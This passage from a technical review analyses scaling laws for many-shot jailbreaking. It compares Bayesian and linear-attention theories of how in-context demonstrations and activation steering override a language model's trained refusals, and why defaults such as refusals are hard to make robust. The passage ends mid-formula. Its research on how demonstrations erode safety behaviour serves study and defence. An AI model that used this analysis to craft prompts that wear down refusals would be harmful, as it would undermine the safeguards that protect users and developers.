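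It is less certain whether language models reason this way without special training. Nguyen and colleagues gave language models regression problems with a description of the likely answer, and told them how precise and reliable the description was. When the models answered without reasoning, they all used very precise descriptions far less than an ideal Bayesian predictor would. With reasoning enabled, most came close to the ideal. The experiment concerned descriptions more than demonstrations, but many-shot NLLs also measure answers given without reasoning, so the result is some reason to doubt that the ideal Bayesian curves apply.

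### Evidence that grows more slowly than the number of shots

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026), the prompt again provides evidence for one of two behaviours, but each demonstration adds less evidence than the one before. The log-odds of the unwanted behaviour are

b + am + γn^(1−α).

Here b is the log-odds with no demonstrations, and γ is the strength of the evidence. The variable m is the amount of activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a network's internal activations to make a trait more or less likely, and a is the effect of one unit of steering. When α = 0, the log-odds grow linearly with n, as in the two-task law. When α is positive, each further demonstration adds less than the one before.

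Bigelow and colleagues tested this formula on yes/no questions about five traits: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism and two nihilistic outlooks. They used up to 128 demonstrations and 33 steering strengths, with 100 random prompts for each combination, and fitted the four constants to the average probabilities. They then predicted the results for steering strengths left out of the fit. The correlation between predicted and measured probabilities, averaged over the traits, was 0.98 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.97 or 0.98 for Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 70B, although the 70B model adopted the traits after only a few examples. The correlation was 0.96 on a task with three possible answers, in which the model had to learn scrambled sentiment labels for financial news.

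The formula gives the number of shots at which the unwanted behaviour becomes more likely than the default:

n\* = [−(am + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α)).

If α is 0.5, halving the initial deficit in log-odds reduces n\* to a quarter. Predicted and measured values of n\* correlated at 0.97 for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B and at 0.91 for Qwen 2.5 7B. As predicted, steering towards a trait shifted the learning curve to fewer shots, and steering away shifted it to more. The formula failed under strong steering, and the answers approached chance even in long prompts.

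These results are good evidence that the effects of steering and demonstrations add on the log-odds scale, but they don't explain the power law, because the derivation assumes one. Bigelow and colleagues take from earlier work that the NLL of the nth demonstration falls as n^(−α). They sum this over n demonstrations and use the total, which is proportional to n^(1−α), as the evidence.

The result also conflicts with the assumption. When the unwanted answer is very likely, its NLL is ≈ e^(−log-odds), so under the formula it falls as exp(−γn^(1−α)). This is slower than an exponential but eventually faster than any power law. With b = −5, γ = 1, α = 0.5 and no steering, the NLL is 0.69 at 25 shots, 0.007 at 100 and less than a millionth at 400. The test compared probabilities, so it could not detect a discrepancy where the probability is already close to 1.

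The NLL can follow a power law all the way to zero only if the log-odds grow as α log n. Every doubling of the number of shots then adds the same amount to the log-odds, about 1 if the exponent is 1.4, and the nth demonstration adds only about α/n. A Bayesian account of the power law has to explain why the evidence from each demonstration shrinks at that rate. The unknown-frequency example does so for α = 1. The formula of Bigelow and colleagues approximates logarithmic growth over a limited range if its own α is close to 1, which may be why it can fit data that look like a power law. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) has since fitted the same kind of S-shaped curve in n^(1−α) to language models that infer a hidden graph's structure from context, so the formula is not specific to personality traits.

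### Power laws in repeated attempts

Some papers on jailbreaking report power laws in the number of independent attempts at the same request, not in the number of demonstrations. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* proves when averaging over requests produces a power law. The negative log of the average success rate falls as a power law with exponent b if the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1) and, under mild conditions, only if it is. The gamma distribution of rates has the same property near zero, and the mathematics is almost identical. The theorem also explains an exception, Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose curve fell faster than any power law. Every request succeeded against that model within the allowed number of attempts, so no group of nearly impossible requests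 slowed the curve's fall.

*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) uses a spin glass, a physics model with many interacting units and many low-energy states, to derive how jailbreak success changes with repeated attempts. As more answers are sampled, the chance that all of them are safe falls as a power law when adversarial text in the prompt has a weak influence, and exponentially when its influence is strong. These exponents describe scaling with the number of answers sampled, so they cannot be compared with those for the number of demonstrations.

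## Predicted curves against measured curves

The comparisons below between theory and many-shot data are new calculations. The formulas come from the theory papers, and the measurements come from the plots and success rates reported by Anil and colleagues. Because the measured exponents are only estimates, the comparisons can rule out large mismatches but cannot confirm close matches.

### From squared error to log-probability

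The conversion from squared error to NLL depends on what the model predicts.

The simplest case is a number with Gaussian noise. Suppose a model predicts y with a bell curve that has mean ŷ and a fixed variance s². Then

NLL = (y − ŷ)²/(2s²) + ½ log(2πs²).

Because the variance is fixed, the NLL is a linear function of the squared error, so the exponent and n_c carry over and only C and K change. If a model instead sets its variance to its own average squared error E, its average NLL is ½ log E plus a constant. When E falls as n^(−α) with no floor, the NLL drops by about 0.35α with every doubling of n, which is not a power law. Once noise makes up most of E, the NLL follows a power law again, because the logarithm is then nearly linear in the small part of E that still changes.

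A choice between refusing and complying works differently. As the probability p of complying approaches 1, the NLL is about 1 − p, while the squared error of the probability is (1 − p)². If the squared error falls with an exponent of 1, the NLL falls with an exponent of about 0.5. Anil and colleagues note the general rule that raising an error to the power k multiplies its exponent by k.

Another reading, which treats the regression output as the log-odds of complying, fails for a single linear layer with fixed weights. The layer averages over the examples, so a longer prompt reduces the scatter of its output but does not change the mean. With Gaussian inputs, the chance of complying with a given request therefore stays either above one half or below it for all n ≥ 1. Claude 2.0 complied with almost no harmful requests after a few demonstrations, but with most of those in the deception category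 after 205. The layer cannot produce that rise because it has no trained default to start from.

### What would play the part of x, w and d

In a language model, x would be the internal representation of a question, and y would be some feature of the answer. The regression weights w would be the rule that connects questions to answers in the demonstrations. The dimension d would be the number of independent ways that rule could vary under the model's prior over rules.

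Under the one-layer law, which gives an error of 1/(1 + n/d) after n shots, a curve that bends at a few dozen shots needs a d of a few dozen. The width of the network is much too large. Llama 3.1 8B represents each token with 4,096 numbers, and a d of 4,096 would give an error of 0.97 after 128 shots, so the demonstrations would have hardly any effect. If the rule were only "comply" or "refuse", d would be 1 and a single demonstration would halve the error. Nobody has independently measured a d of a few dozen, and if d is chosen to fit the curve, the law no longer predicts where the curve bends.

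Experimenters can directly control the input dimension by giving real language models regression problems. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen-3 models with up to 49 examples of an unknown function of one to four inputs. It found no noticeable difference in error between low and high dimensions. If the functions were linear, the theory would predict that a function of four inputs takes four times as many examples to learn as a function of one.

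The result is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems. The functions were random curves and surfaces, not straight lines. In the stated settings, the noise also had the same variance as the function, so even a perfect prediction would reduce the average absolute error by only about 29% compared with always guessing the mean. Differences between dimensions would be hard to see in such a narrow range.

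### The shape

The one-layer law, 1/(1 + n/d), has the bounded form that Anil and colleagues fitted to the psychopathy questions, but it applies only to networks retrained at each context length. Their experiment kept the model's weights fixed as the number of shots changed. With fixed weights, a single layer gives C/n + K, which is steepest at the first few shots, where the measured curve is flat.

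A better learner can produce the bounded shape with one set of weights. For isotropic inputs and large d, the error E of the best ridge regression, not counting the noise in the new output, satisfies

E = 1/(1 + (n/d)/(ρ + E)),

where ρ is the noise variance relative to the signal. Without noise the solution is the straight line 1 − n/d. When ρ is much larger than 1, E hardly matters in the denominator, and the solution is close to 1/(1 + n/(ρd)). This is a bounded power law with α = 1 and n_c = ρd. With ρ = 10, for instance, the error reaches about one half at n = 10d.

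Trained transformers can come close to ridge regression, so this is a plausible explanation for the measured shape. But any method that handles noisy examples well would produce the same shape, so the shape gives little support to linear attention in particular. We also couldn't infer the dimension d from n_c, because n_c depends on the noise as well. Matching the shape is a lenient test, since Arora and colleagues found that several rival formulas fit about equally well.

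### The exponent and the hidden floor

One-layer isotropic regression and simple averaging over demonstrations both give an exponent of 1. Power-law data can give almost any exponent, depending on νβ, the rate at which the unexplained signal shrinks as a learner picks up more directions. A fit with some value of νβ is therefore weak evidence unless someone measured νβ first.

The yes/no questions are the harder test for theories that commit to a number. Their NLL has an apparent exponent between 1.2 and 1.7. A floor cannot reconcile this with a true exponent of 1. The slope of C n^(−α) + K on logarithmic axes is

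−α × C n^(−α)/(C n^(−α) + K),

which is never steeper than −α. The bounded law is never steeper than that either. So the one-layer law fails here if one converts squared error as for Gaussian noise. Noisy regression on power-law data fails too, because its exponent, νβ/(1 + νβ), is always below 1. Converting through log-odds can give steeper stretches, but the conversion then produces the measured exponent, and the theory's own exponent of 1 plays little part in it.

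For free text, by contrast, the apparent exponents are tiny, but a floor in the NLL could make larger exponents look this small. The table compares three curves that fall from an NLL of 560 to 420 after 64 shots. These values are within the range of the published plots for harmful requests.

| Shots | No floor, exponent 0.07 | 400 + 160 n^(−0.5) | 400 + 180/(1 + n/8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 560 | 560 | 560 |
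| 2 | 534 | 513 | 544 |
| 4 | 509 | 480 | 520 |
| 8 | 485 | 457 | 490 |
| 16 | 462 | 440 | 460 |
| 32 | 441 | 428 | 436 |
| 64 | 420 | 420 | 420 |

Someone who knew only the endpoints of the second curve and ignored its floor would report an exponent of 0.07 instead of 0.5.

Anil and colleagues plotted nearly straight lines for these requests, which probably excludes the second curve. At 8 shots, that curve lies 28 units below the straight line, about a sixth of the plot's height, and has already completed three quarters of its fall. A curve with a lower floor is much harder to exclude. With a floor of 300 and the same endpoints, the exponent is 0.19 and the curve is only 8 units below the line at 8 shots.

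The third curve, a bounded power law with an exponent of 1, n_c = 8 and a floor of 400, is also nearly straight over this range. It starts flat, steepens and flattens again, but stays within about 11 units, or roughly 2%, of the straight line. The free-text curves are therefore compatible with an exponent of 0.07, an exponent of 1, and many values in between.

An error floor well above zero seems more plausible than νβ = 0.07. If νβ were 0.07, halving the error would take about 20,000 times as many examples. The first 4,096 directions would also leave 56% of the signal unexplained, so a network as wide as Llama 3.1 8B could not represent most of what it had to learn.

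A separate measurement could narrow the range. A helpful-only model wrote the harmful answers, and no other model can, on average, predict them better than it can. Its NLL on its own answers is therefore a lower limit for K.

Estimating the floor from the curve alone is less reliable. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) estimates floors for curves of loss against training data by trying values in steps of 0.01 and keeping whichever makes the remaining curve straightest on logarithmic axes. This is a reasonable way to estimate an exponent if the curve is a power law, but the straightness isn't evidence of a power law, because the floor was chosen to produce it.

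### Model size

A larger network has a lower floor and the same context exponent, both in the theory of Bordelon and colleagues and in the double scaling law for TruthfulQA and GSM8K. This agreement is more informative than a match in the shape of the curves, because model size could have changed the exponent in the theory instead.

The theory also makes a sharper prediction, that the exponent for parameters should be less than a third of the exponent for shots, and the same fits could test it. In the theory, width and context length have the same exponent, νβ. A transformer's parameter count grows roughly as its depth times the square of its width. If depth grows with width in the most efficient way, the exponent for parameters is νβ/(2 + ν). If depth and width grow in proportion, the depth term dominates and the exponent is β/3. Both values are less than a third of νβ because the variance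 of the inputs is finite only if ν exceeds 1. Anil and colleagues fitted the exponents for parameters and shots but did not print them.

The finding that larger models often have larger exponents is harder to explain with separate terms. A floor in the smaller models' NLL could make their exponents look smaller than they are. Suppose two models have NLLs of 3/n and 3/n + 0.3 after n shots. Between 4 and 32 shots, a power law without a floor gives the first an exponent of 1 and the second an exponent of 0.47. On a yes/no question, if all prompts were alike, the floor of 0.3 would also prevent the second model from giving the unwanted answer more than about 74% of the time, however many demonstrations it saw. Success rates for the smaller models at high shot counts would show whether they level off like this.

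The existing evidence suggests that floors are not the whole explanation. If model size changed only the floor, the double scaling law would fit every dataset, but Anil and colleagues report that it does not seem to hold for the psychopathy questions.

Adding the effects of model size and shots on the log-odds scale does not produce a larger exponent either. When the unwanted answer is likely, its NLL is about e^(−log-odds), so a fixed increase in log-odds for larger models would multiply the NLL by a constant. This lowers the line without making it steeper. The exponent can grow with model size only if size changes how much each further demonstration contributes. The additive theory has no such interaction, though a larger n_c in small models could produce a similar effect over a short range of shots.

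In Akata and colleagues' experiments, the Qwen-3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters made noticeably smaller errors than the one with 8 billion, but did not differ significantly from each other. This would be expected if size stops helping once something else, such as noise or the number of examples, limits performance. Three sizes are too few to distinguish a change in floor from a change in exponent.

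### Do language models learn by gradient descent?

All the exponents derived for deeper linear attention depend on the assumption that layers act as steps of gradient descent on the examples. Researchers disagree about whether real language models do anything similar, and Lu and colleagues see no consensus on which algorithm full transformers use even for regression.

The most general argument in favour comes from Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*. They consider an attention layer followed by a feed-forward network with first weight matrix W. Let a be the attention output without the examples, and a + δ the output with them. One can remove the examples and obtain exactly the same result by adding

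(Wδ)aᵀ/|a|²

to W. The added matrix has rank 1, meaning that it changes the network's response in only one input direction. As the prompt grows token by token, the successive changes to W form a sequence that one can write as gradient descent.

The equivalence is exact, but it holds for any prompt and even for an untrained network, so it cannot show that a model has learned to learn. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that any sequence of additive updates can be written as gradient descent if the loss can be chosen anew at each step. Their experiments provide stronger evidence. They fine-tuned the feed-forward weights of a transformer trained on linear regression, using the same examples as in the prompt. Fine-tuning and prompting reduced the error similarly, and the two sets of weight changes pointed in similar directions. The test did not involve a language model. The weight change equivalent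 to a prompt also depends on the final question, so prompting is not exactly the same as one round of fine-tuning.

*The Alchemy of Thought* (Narnoli and Surdeanu, 2026) summarises earlier work for and against the view that in-context learning is a form of gradient descent. Dai and colleagues proposed this interpretation after comparing in-context learning with explicit fine-tuning. Deutch and colleagues later found problems with the measures and baselines in that comparison, and only a weak correlation between the two processes. Shen and colleagues pointed out that the hand-built weights in the theoretical constructions have different properties from the weights of real models. In support of the view, Zhou and colleagues found that rare examples influence language models more than expected ones do, as they would if the models learned from their errors. A Bayesian learner would also react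 more strongly to surprising examples, so this result is not specific to gradient descent.

Narnoli and Surdeanu compared three language models with two simple classifiers on six text-classification datasets, using 1 to 30 examples. One classifier was logistic regression, which can be trained by gradient descent. The other was a nearest-neighbour method, which took a vote among the most similar examples. The language models' answers agreed slightly more often with the nearest-neighbour method.

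The design may have favoured that outcome, because the researchers chose every example for its similarity to the test item. On some datasets the language models also relied heavily on what they already knew. GPT-4o-mini classified the sentiment of film reviews with 92% accuracy whether it had seen one example or 30, while both classifiers stayed below 75%. In Akata and colleagues' regression experiments, by contrast, the models made much smaller errors than would be expected from copying the nearest example. Their errors approached those of Gaussian-process regression, a statistical method that can fit smooth curves of any shape.

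Third, transformers may use a faster method than gradient descent. Fu and colleagues, whose work Narnoli and Surdeanu also describe, argued that transformers resemble Newton's method, which uses curvature to take better steps. This would not change the context exponent, because both methods reach the same least-squares solution with enough layers, but it would change the prediction about model size. With gradient descent, L layers learn the directions whose variance exceeds about 1/L of the largest. A standard iteration of Newton's method squares the remaining error factor at each step, so L layers learn directions with variance down to about 2^(−L) of the largest. The floor from limited depth would then shrink exponentially with L instead of as L^(−β), and be negligible after a few dozen layers.

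The dispute therefore matters less for the exponent α than one might expect, unless language models mostly copy from similar examples, but it matters a great deal for whether depth can explain the floors.

### Predicting an exponent before measuring it

The strongest support for any of these theories would be an exponent derived from the data and then found in the measured curve. This has worked in artificial settings. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on sequences of coin flips, with each sequence coming from one of N biased coins. They calculated in advance how the loss should fall with the number of flips, n, as the model infers which coin produced them. With three coins, the loss above its floor eventually falls exponentially. As N grows, the curve approaches 1/(2n), a power law with an exponent of 1.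 The trained networks closely followed the calculated curves.

An explanation of many-shot jailbreaking needs a control like the number of coins. The counterpart in pretraining text would be whether it contains a few distinct kinds of speaker or a continuous range of them. But Riechers and colleagues point out that natural language has a second, independent source of power laws, the nesting of phrases within phrases, so we can't tell from a power law in a language model's loss which of the two produced it.

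For real text, Cagnetta and colleagues come closest. They measured how next-token loss falls as the number of preceding tokens grows, and found exponents of 0.325 for a collection of simple stories and 0.265 for Wikipedia articles. Several architectures gave similar exponents, as did a method that uses only the frequencies of word sequences, so the exponent seems to depend on the text rather than the network.

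However, these context exponents were measured, not predicted. Counting every long word sequence is impossible, so the researchers took the exponents from the losses of trained models. They then combined each one with the rate at which correlations between tokens fade with distance to predict how loss falls with the amount of training data. The predicted exponents, 0.185 and 0.141, agreed well with experiments.

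There are two other gaps between this work and the many-shot curve. The context exponents describe ordinary text over a few tens of tokens, but a single demonstration can be longer than that. The fits also appear to leave out the floor, which is unlikely to be zero in natural text, so the true exponents could be larger. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) starts one step further back and derives scaling laws from word-frequency statistics, but it leaves the numerical values of the exponents for a future theory to explain.

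Regression with real language models is a more direct test. For the roughest family of one-input functions that Akata and colleagues used, the variance along direction k falls as k^(−2), which gives νβ = 1. With noisy outputs, the error above the noise should fall with an exponent of 0.5. For the smoothest family, the exponent should be close to 1. The measured curves were steeper for smoother functions, as predicted. Fitting their exponents would show whether the values also match, although a match would support any near-optimal regression method, not gradient descent in particular.

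The same approach could work for many-shot prompts. A researcher would record a model's internal representations of many demonstration questions and measure how quickly their variance falls from one direction to the next. They would then measure how much of the difference between the unwanted answers and the default ones remains unexplained after the first k directions. The rate at which this remainder falls as k grows is νβ, which gives a predicted exponent before anyone runs a long prompt. The choice of layer and the way of representing an answer as numbers would have to stay the same across tasks, because otherwise the method could be adjusted to fit any curve.

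## Theory of context against a trained default

The regression models described so far have no trained default because their regression weights w average zero over the training tasks. With no examples, the best prediction is zero for every input. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) also draws its tasks around zero. Demonstrations in such a model provide information about the task but don't have to override a default.

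Training tasks that cluster around a non-zero vector w0 give the network a default. Subtracting w0 · x from every output recovers the old problem, with w − w0 in place of w, but the network has to do this subtraction itself, and a single layer of linear attention can't.

### A learned starting point

Zhang, Wu and Bartlett (2024), in *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block*, compared linear attention alone with linear attention followed by a feed-forward layer, which applies the same transformation to every token. They made the feed-forward layer linear too. With attention alone, the best possible error grows with the length of w0. For inputs of variance 1 it exceeds the error of the full block by at least 2|w0|²/(3(n + 1)). With the feed-forward layer, the best error does not depend on w0 at all, and the best block estimates the regression weights as

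ŵ = w0 + Γ (1/n) Σ (y_i − w0 · x_i) x_i.

This is one step of gradient descent that starts from w0 instead of from zero. For example, the hidden multiplier in the earlier pairs (2, 6) and (−1, −3) is 3. A default multiplier of 1 predicts 2 and −1, so it misses by 4 and −2. Multiplying each miss by its input and averaging the results gives 5. With Γ = 0.5, the estimate moves from 1 to 3.5, slightly past the correct value of 3. With no examples, the block would use its default.

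Zhang, Wu and Bartlett also trained six-layer GPT-2 networks with and without feed-forward layers, on noiseless tasks with 20 dimensions and 40 examples. When the tasks averaged zero, the loss was 0.003 with feed-forward layers and 0.024 without them. When every entry of w0 was 10, the loss was 0.013 with them and 8.871 without them. A default that large contributes about 2,000 to the variance of the outputs, so even the loss of 8.871 is less than half a percent of that variance. Depth apparently makes up for most of what a single attention layer lacks.

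One gradient step from a default still does not behave like a language model under many-shot prompting. If the inputs are isotropic and Γ is a fixed number γ times the identity, the average estimate moves to w0 + γ(w − w0) at the first example and stays there. More examples only reduce the scatter around it. Claude 2.0 instead became gradually more likely to comply as examples were added. One gradient step can reproduce a gradual change only if the step size grows with the number of examples.

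### How many examples a default is worth

An ideal Bayesian learner does take steps of that kind. Zhang, Wu and Bartlett show that the best possible method for these tasks is ridge regression centred on w0. Suppose that the training tasks scatter around w0 with variance ψ² in every direction, and that the outputs have noise of variance σ². The best estimate is then the w that minimises

Σ (y_i − w · x_i)² + λ|w − w0|², with λ = σ²/ψ².

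The first term pulls w towards the examples and the second pulls it back to the default. Now let the examples demonstrate a task w\*, with inputs of variance 1 that cover all directions evenly. Apart from noise, the first term is n|w − w\*|². Setting the derivative to zero gives

ŵ = (n w\* + λ w0)/(n + λ).

The estimate is a weighted average in which the default counts as much as λ examples. Its squared distance from the demonstrated task is

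(λ/(n + λ))² |w0 − w\*|².

The table shows how much of the original squared distance is left.

| Examples | λ = 50 | λ = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 69% | 91% |
| 50 | 25% | 64% |
| 100 | 11% | 44% |
| 200 | 4% | 25% |
| 450 | 1% | 9% |
| 1,800 | 0.07% | 1% |

This is a bounded power law with an exponent of 2, n_c = λ and no floor. The fraction λ/(n + λ) is also the share of attention that the start marker receives in Anil and colleagues' toy model, where λ = e^s. An attention head with a start marker could therefore produce the gradual change that a fixed gradient step cannot.

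A developer could strengthen the default in two ways, though neither prevents the examples from eventually overriding it. Moving w0 further from the unwanted behaviour multiplies the whole curve by a constant, which raises only the intercept. Doubling the distance roughly doubles the number of examples needed to reach a given small error. Raising λ lengthens the flat stretch before the curve falls, without changing its height at zero examples.

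On long prompts, the effects of λ and the distance |w0 − w\*| are hard to tell apart. Once n is much larger than λ, the remaining squared distance is about λ²|w0 − w\*|²/n², so doubling λ has the same effect as doubling |w0 − w\*|. On shorter prompts, a larger λ can look like a smaller exponent, as a larger n_c can in any bounded power law. For example, at 50 examples the slope on log-log axes is −1 for λ = 50 and −0.4 for λ = 200.

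Noise in the examples adds an error that shrinks only as 1/n on long prompts, so the exponent depends on how far the demonstrated task is from the default. If that distance is about the same as for a typical training task, the total error is proportional to λ/(n + λ), and the exponent is 1. If the squared distance is 100 times the typical one, the exponent is close to 2 when n is well above λ, until noise becomes the main source of error at around n = 100λ. A behaviour far outside the usual range would then start with a higher error that falls more steeply. The yes/no curves of Anil and colleagues have apparent exponents between 1.2 and 1.7, which lie between these values. That may be a coincidence, because the theory assumes numerical answers with Gaussian noise, not yes/no answers.

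A default is harder to override when λ is large. By definition, λ is large if the training examples were noisy or the training tasks varied little around w0. If almost every training context called for the default, it is reasonable for the model to treat a few odd examples as noise.

### Directions that context cannot reach

Training tasks can vary more in some directions than in others. If their variance along direction k is ψ_k², the default carries as much weight as σ²/ψ_k² examples along that direction. If the variance is a hundredth of the usual value, overriding the default takes a hundred times as many examples. If it is zero, no number of examples is enough, because the learner treats any departure from the default along that direction as noise.

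The linear-attention layer of Lu and colleagues fails in the same way when it trains on too few tasks, which happens when κ, the ratio of training tasks to dimensions, is below the transition at 1. At κ = 0.5, with long contexts and plentiful training data, the layer misses about half of a new task's signal however long the prompt is. Their tasks average zero, but after subtracting w0, the same argument applies to the gap between a default and a demonstrated behaviour.

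This is a weak defence by itself. The half is an average over random tasks, but an attacker doesn't choose tasks at random, and a behaviour that lies entirely within the directions that varied in training is fully learnable. Pretraining text also contains a lot of bad behaviour, so the variance along the relevant directions is probably not zero before post-training. Post-training would have to make the network unresponsive along those directions.

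If it succeeded, the model would lose useful abilities, because the same matrix Γ handles welcome and unwelcome examples. For instance, if insulting a user and writing a cruel character's dialogue differ from the default along the same direction, a model that could not learn to insult users from examples could not learn to write the dialogue from examples either.

Suppose the examples in every training context depart from the default along some direction, but the correct answer is the default in half of the contexts and the demonstrated behaviour in the other half. A single linear layer cannot distinguish the two kinds of context. On long contexts, its best step goes halfway from the default to the demonstrated behaviour, so a quarter of the squared distance remains however many examples are added. Harmful demonstrations therefore never fully succeed, but the model falls equally short when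 a user legitimately wants it to follow the examples. A nonlinear network could do better if something in the prompt distinguishes the two cases.

### Strong and weak directions

Letey and colleagues treat the cases between full variance and none, calculating how a linear layer's error depends on the match between training tasks and test tasks. The mismatch here is in w, separate from the mismatch in the inputs that makes deep linear models brittle. The error has two parts. The test tasks affect the first only through their overall size. The second depends on the directions in which the test tasks vary, and it is larger when the training tasks varied little in those directions.

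With unlimited training data and tasks, the second part has a simple form. Let c be the variance of the training tasks along some direction, relative to the average direction, and let ρ be the noise variance relative to the signal. The fraction of a task's squared size along that direction that the layer misses is

(s/(c + s))², with s = (1 + ρ)d/n.

This is the Bayesian formula with λ replaced by (1 + ρ)d/c. The linear layer performs worse because it cannot correct for chance correlations between the inputs.

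One of their examples has 120 dimensions, 240 examples per context and 1% noise, and the variance of the training tasks declines evenly from the strongest direction to the weakest. By this formula, the layer misses about 4% of a task that lies along the strongest direction and 94% of one along the weakest. If the layer were retrained for each prompt length, it would need about 61 examples to cut the missed fraction to 25% for the strongest direction and 7,300 for the weakest. If it instead keeps the weights it learned at 240 examples, it will still miss 94% along the weakest direction however long the prompt gets, whereas an ideal learner would eventually learn the task given enough examples.

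The result seems to extend beyond linear attention. Letey and colleagues trained a two-layer softmax transformer with feed-forward layers and varied the test tasks. Their measure had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the resulting errors. A much cruder measure, which weights each test direction by the inverse of its training variance, reached 0.96. So the details of the formula matter less than which directions had high variance in training.

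As the number of training tasks grew, the linear layer's error fell for test tasks like those in training but rose for some weak directions. When tasks were scarce, training on a narrower set of tasks than the test set could give a lower test error than training on matching tasks, because the layer learned a few important directions well instead of many badly. For a defender, the number of post-training tasks is therefore a poor guide to how easily context can move the model, and the directions those tasks cover are more informative.

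### Fine-tuning a default into linear attention

In all of these calculations, one round of training produces both the default and the ability to learn from context. Language models acquire most of their defaults later, and Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026) analyse that order in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*. They pretrain a linear-attention layer on tasks that average zero, fine-tune it to answer one task, w0, with no examples in the prompt, and then test it on prompts that demonstrate either w0 or its opposite, −w0. The opposite task is the closest thing in regression theory to demonstrations that contradict a trained default.

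The layer has a query-key matrix, which sets how much each token counts for the final answer, and a value matrix, which sets what each token contributes. The table gives the errors above the noise level for d = 20, scaled so that always predicting zero scores 1. The last two columns assume unlimited demonstrations.

| Fine-tuning | No examples | Default demonstrated | Opposite demonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|
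| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All weights | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Value matrix only | 0.083 | 0.0017 | 0.0017 |
| Value matrix, with demonstrations of the default added to training | 0.083 | 0 | 0.0069 |

A layer that kept its default despite unlimited opposite demonstrations would score 4 in the last column, because its answers would be wrong by twice the signal. None of the layers comes close to that score. Fine-tuning only the value matrix gives a good default that context overrides almost completely. Adding demonstrations of the default to the training raises the error on the opposite task fourfold, but that error was tiny to begin with.

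Fine-tuning all the weights makes the layer answer perfectly with no examples, but it removes the layer's ability to learn from context. Many demonstrations then drive its answer to zero, even if they demonstrate the default itself.

This is because the default enters the formulas through the final question's contribution to the attention average, which is one of n + 1 terms. Its share therefore shrinks roughly as 1/(n + 1), whatever the other terms contain. In the Bayesian calculation, this corresponds to a λ of about 1. When only the value matrix has changed, one contradictory example is enough, on average, to cancel the default. Refusals that persist through dozens of demonstrations must depend on something stronger, such as a start marker with a high attention score or layers that weigh the evidence.

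Kim and colleagues found that harmless examples and meaningless filler weakened refusals in Llama models about as much as harmful examples did. One possible explanation is dilution, in which any added text reduces the trained default's share of attention. Nobody appears to have tested whether this happens in Llama.

Lee and colleagues treat a high error on the opposite task as damage, because they want fine-tuned models to keep learning from examples. A safety team would want that error on some tasks but not on others, and the theory shows that this is hard to achieve. For tasks of the same size, the harm from tuning the layer to demonstrations of the default grows as (1 − cosine)², where the cosine measures a task's similarity to w0, so a task unrelated to the default suffers a quarter as much as the opposite task. In simulations with d = 5, fine-tuning all the weights on prompts both with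 and without demonstrations kept the error on w0 low and made the error on −w0 higher than fine-tuning the value matrix did. This comes nearest to a defence, but the model again loses a general ability to learn from examples.

They also fine-tuned a language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to answer humanities questions from the MMLU benchmark without examples in the prompt. Changing all the weights improved accuracy without examples but reduced it with seven examples. Changing only the value matrices avoided this loss. Adding seven-shot prompts to the training improved seven-shot accuracy in the humanities but lowered it in science and mathematics. These results agree with the theory, but the examples all gave correct answers, so the experiment does not show how a fine-tuned model responds to demonstrations that contradict its default.

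### Why larger models might give way more easily

Model size could affect which directions context can reach. In *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) represent size by the rank r of the attention matrix in a single linear layer. A layer of rank r can respond to only r directions, and they prove that the best r directions are those in which the inputs vary most. A higher-rank layer keeps these directions and adds weaker ones, in which the inputs vary less. Shi, Wei and colleagues mention toxic material in the pretraining data as one thing the weaker directions might represent.

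After training on long contexts, the error on a noiseless task with n examples is approximately

U + ((r + 1)A + rU)/n,

where A is the part of the signal in the directions the layer covers and U is the part in the rest. A larger r lowers the floor U but raises the coefficient of 1/n, because each added direction also brings in chance correlations. Suppose 10 directions contain 80% of the signal and 50 directions contain all of it. The smaller layer has an error of 0.2 + 10.8/n and the larger one 51/n. The larger layer does worse up to about 200 examples. At 1,000 examples its error is 0.05, against 0.21 for the smaller layer.

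For many-shot prompts, the theory predicts that context can eventually override more behaviours in larger models, but that larger models need more demonstrations to do so. The first prediction is plausible. The second conflicts with Anil and colleagues' finding that larger models needed fewer demonstrations. The theory also gives an exponent of 1 at every model size, so it cannot explain why the exponent would grow with size.

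Shi and colleagues support their theory with experiments on Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The models classified sentences after seeing 16 labelled examples, and the researchers reversed a growing share of those labels. The small models' accuracy stayed roughly flat and seldom fell below chance, while the large models increasingly followed the reversed labels. This is direct evidence that context overrides what larger models learned in pretraining, with or without instruction tuning.

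The theory fits this experiment less well than it first appears to. It treats wrong labels as random noise, which larger layers absorb in more directions, but reversing every label consistently demonstrates the task −w. A linear layer of any rank would learn −w along the directions it covers. The theory also doesn't explain why the small models stuck to their pretrained answers, because its tasks average zero and so its models have no default answer to keep. In the Bayesian account, larger models would have a smaller λ or get more evidence from each example, but neither follows from the rank of a matrix.

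### Can a long enough prompt elicit anything?

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) argue more generally that if a model shows a behaviour with any probability above zero, some prompt will bring it out, and that alignment cannot prevent this by only making the behaviour rare.

Their argument does not involve attention or regression. They write the model's distribution over texts as a mixture of a badly behaved component, with a small weight p, and a well-behaved one. Each sentence of a suitable prompt is more probable under the bad component, and on average it adds at least b to the logarithm of the odds in that component's favour. Conditioning on the prompt updates the weights by Bayes' theorem. A prompt of

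(log(1/p) + log(1/ε) + log 4)/b

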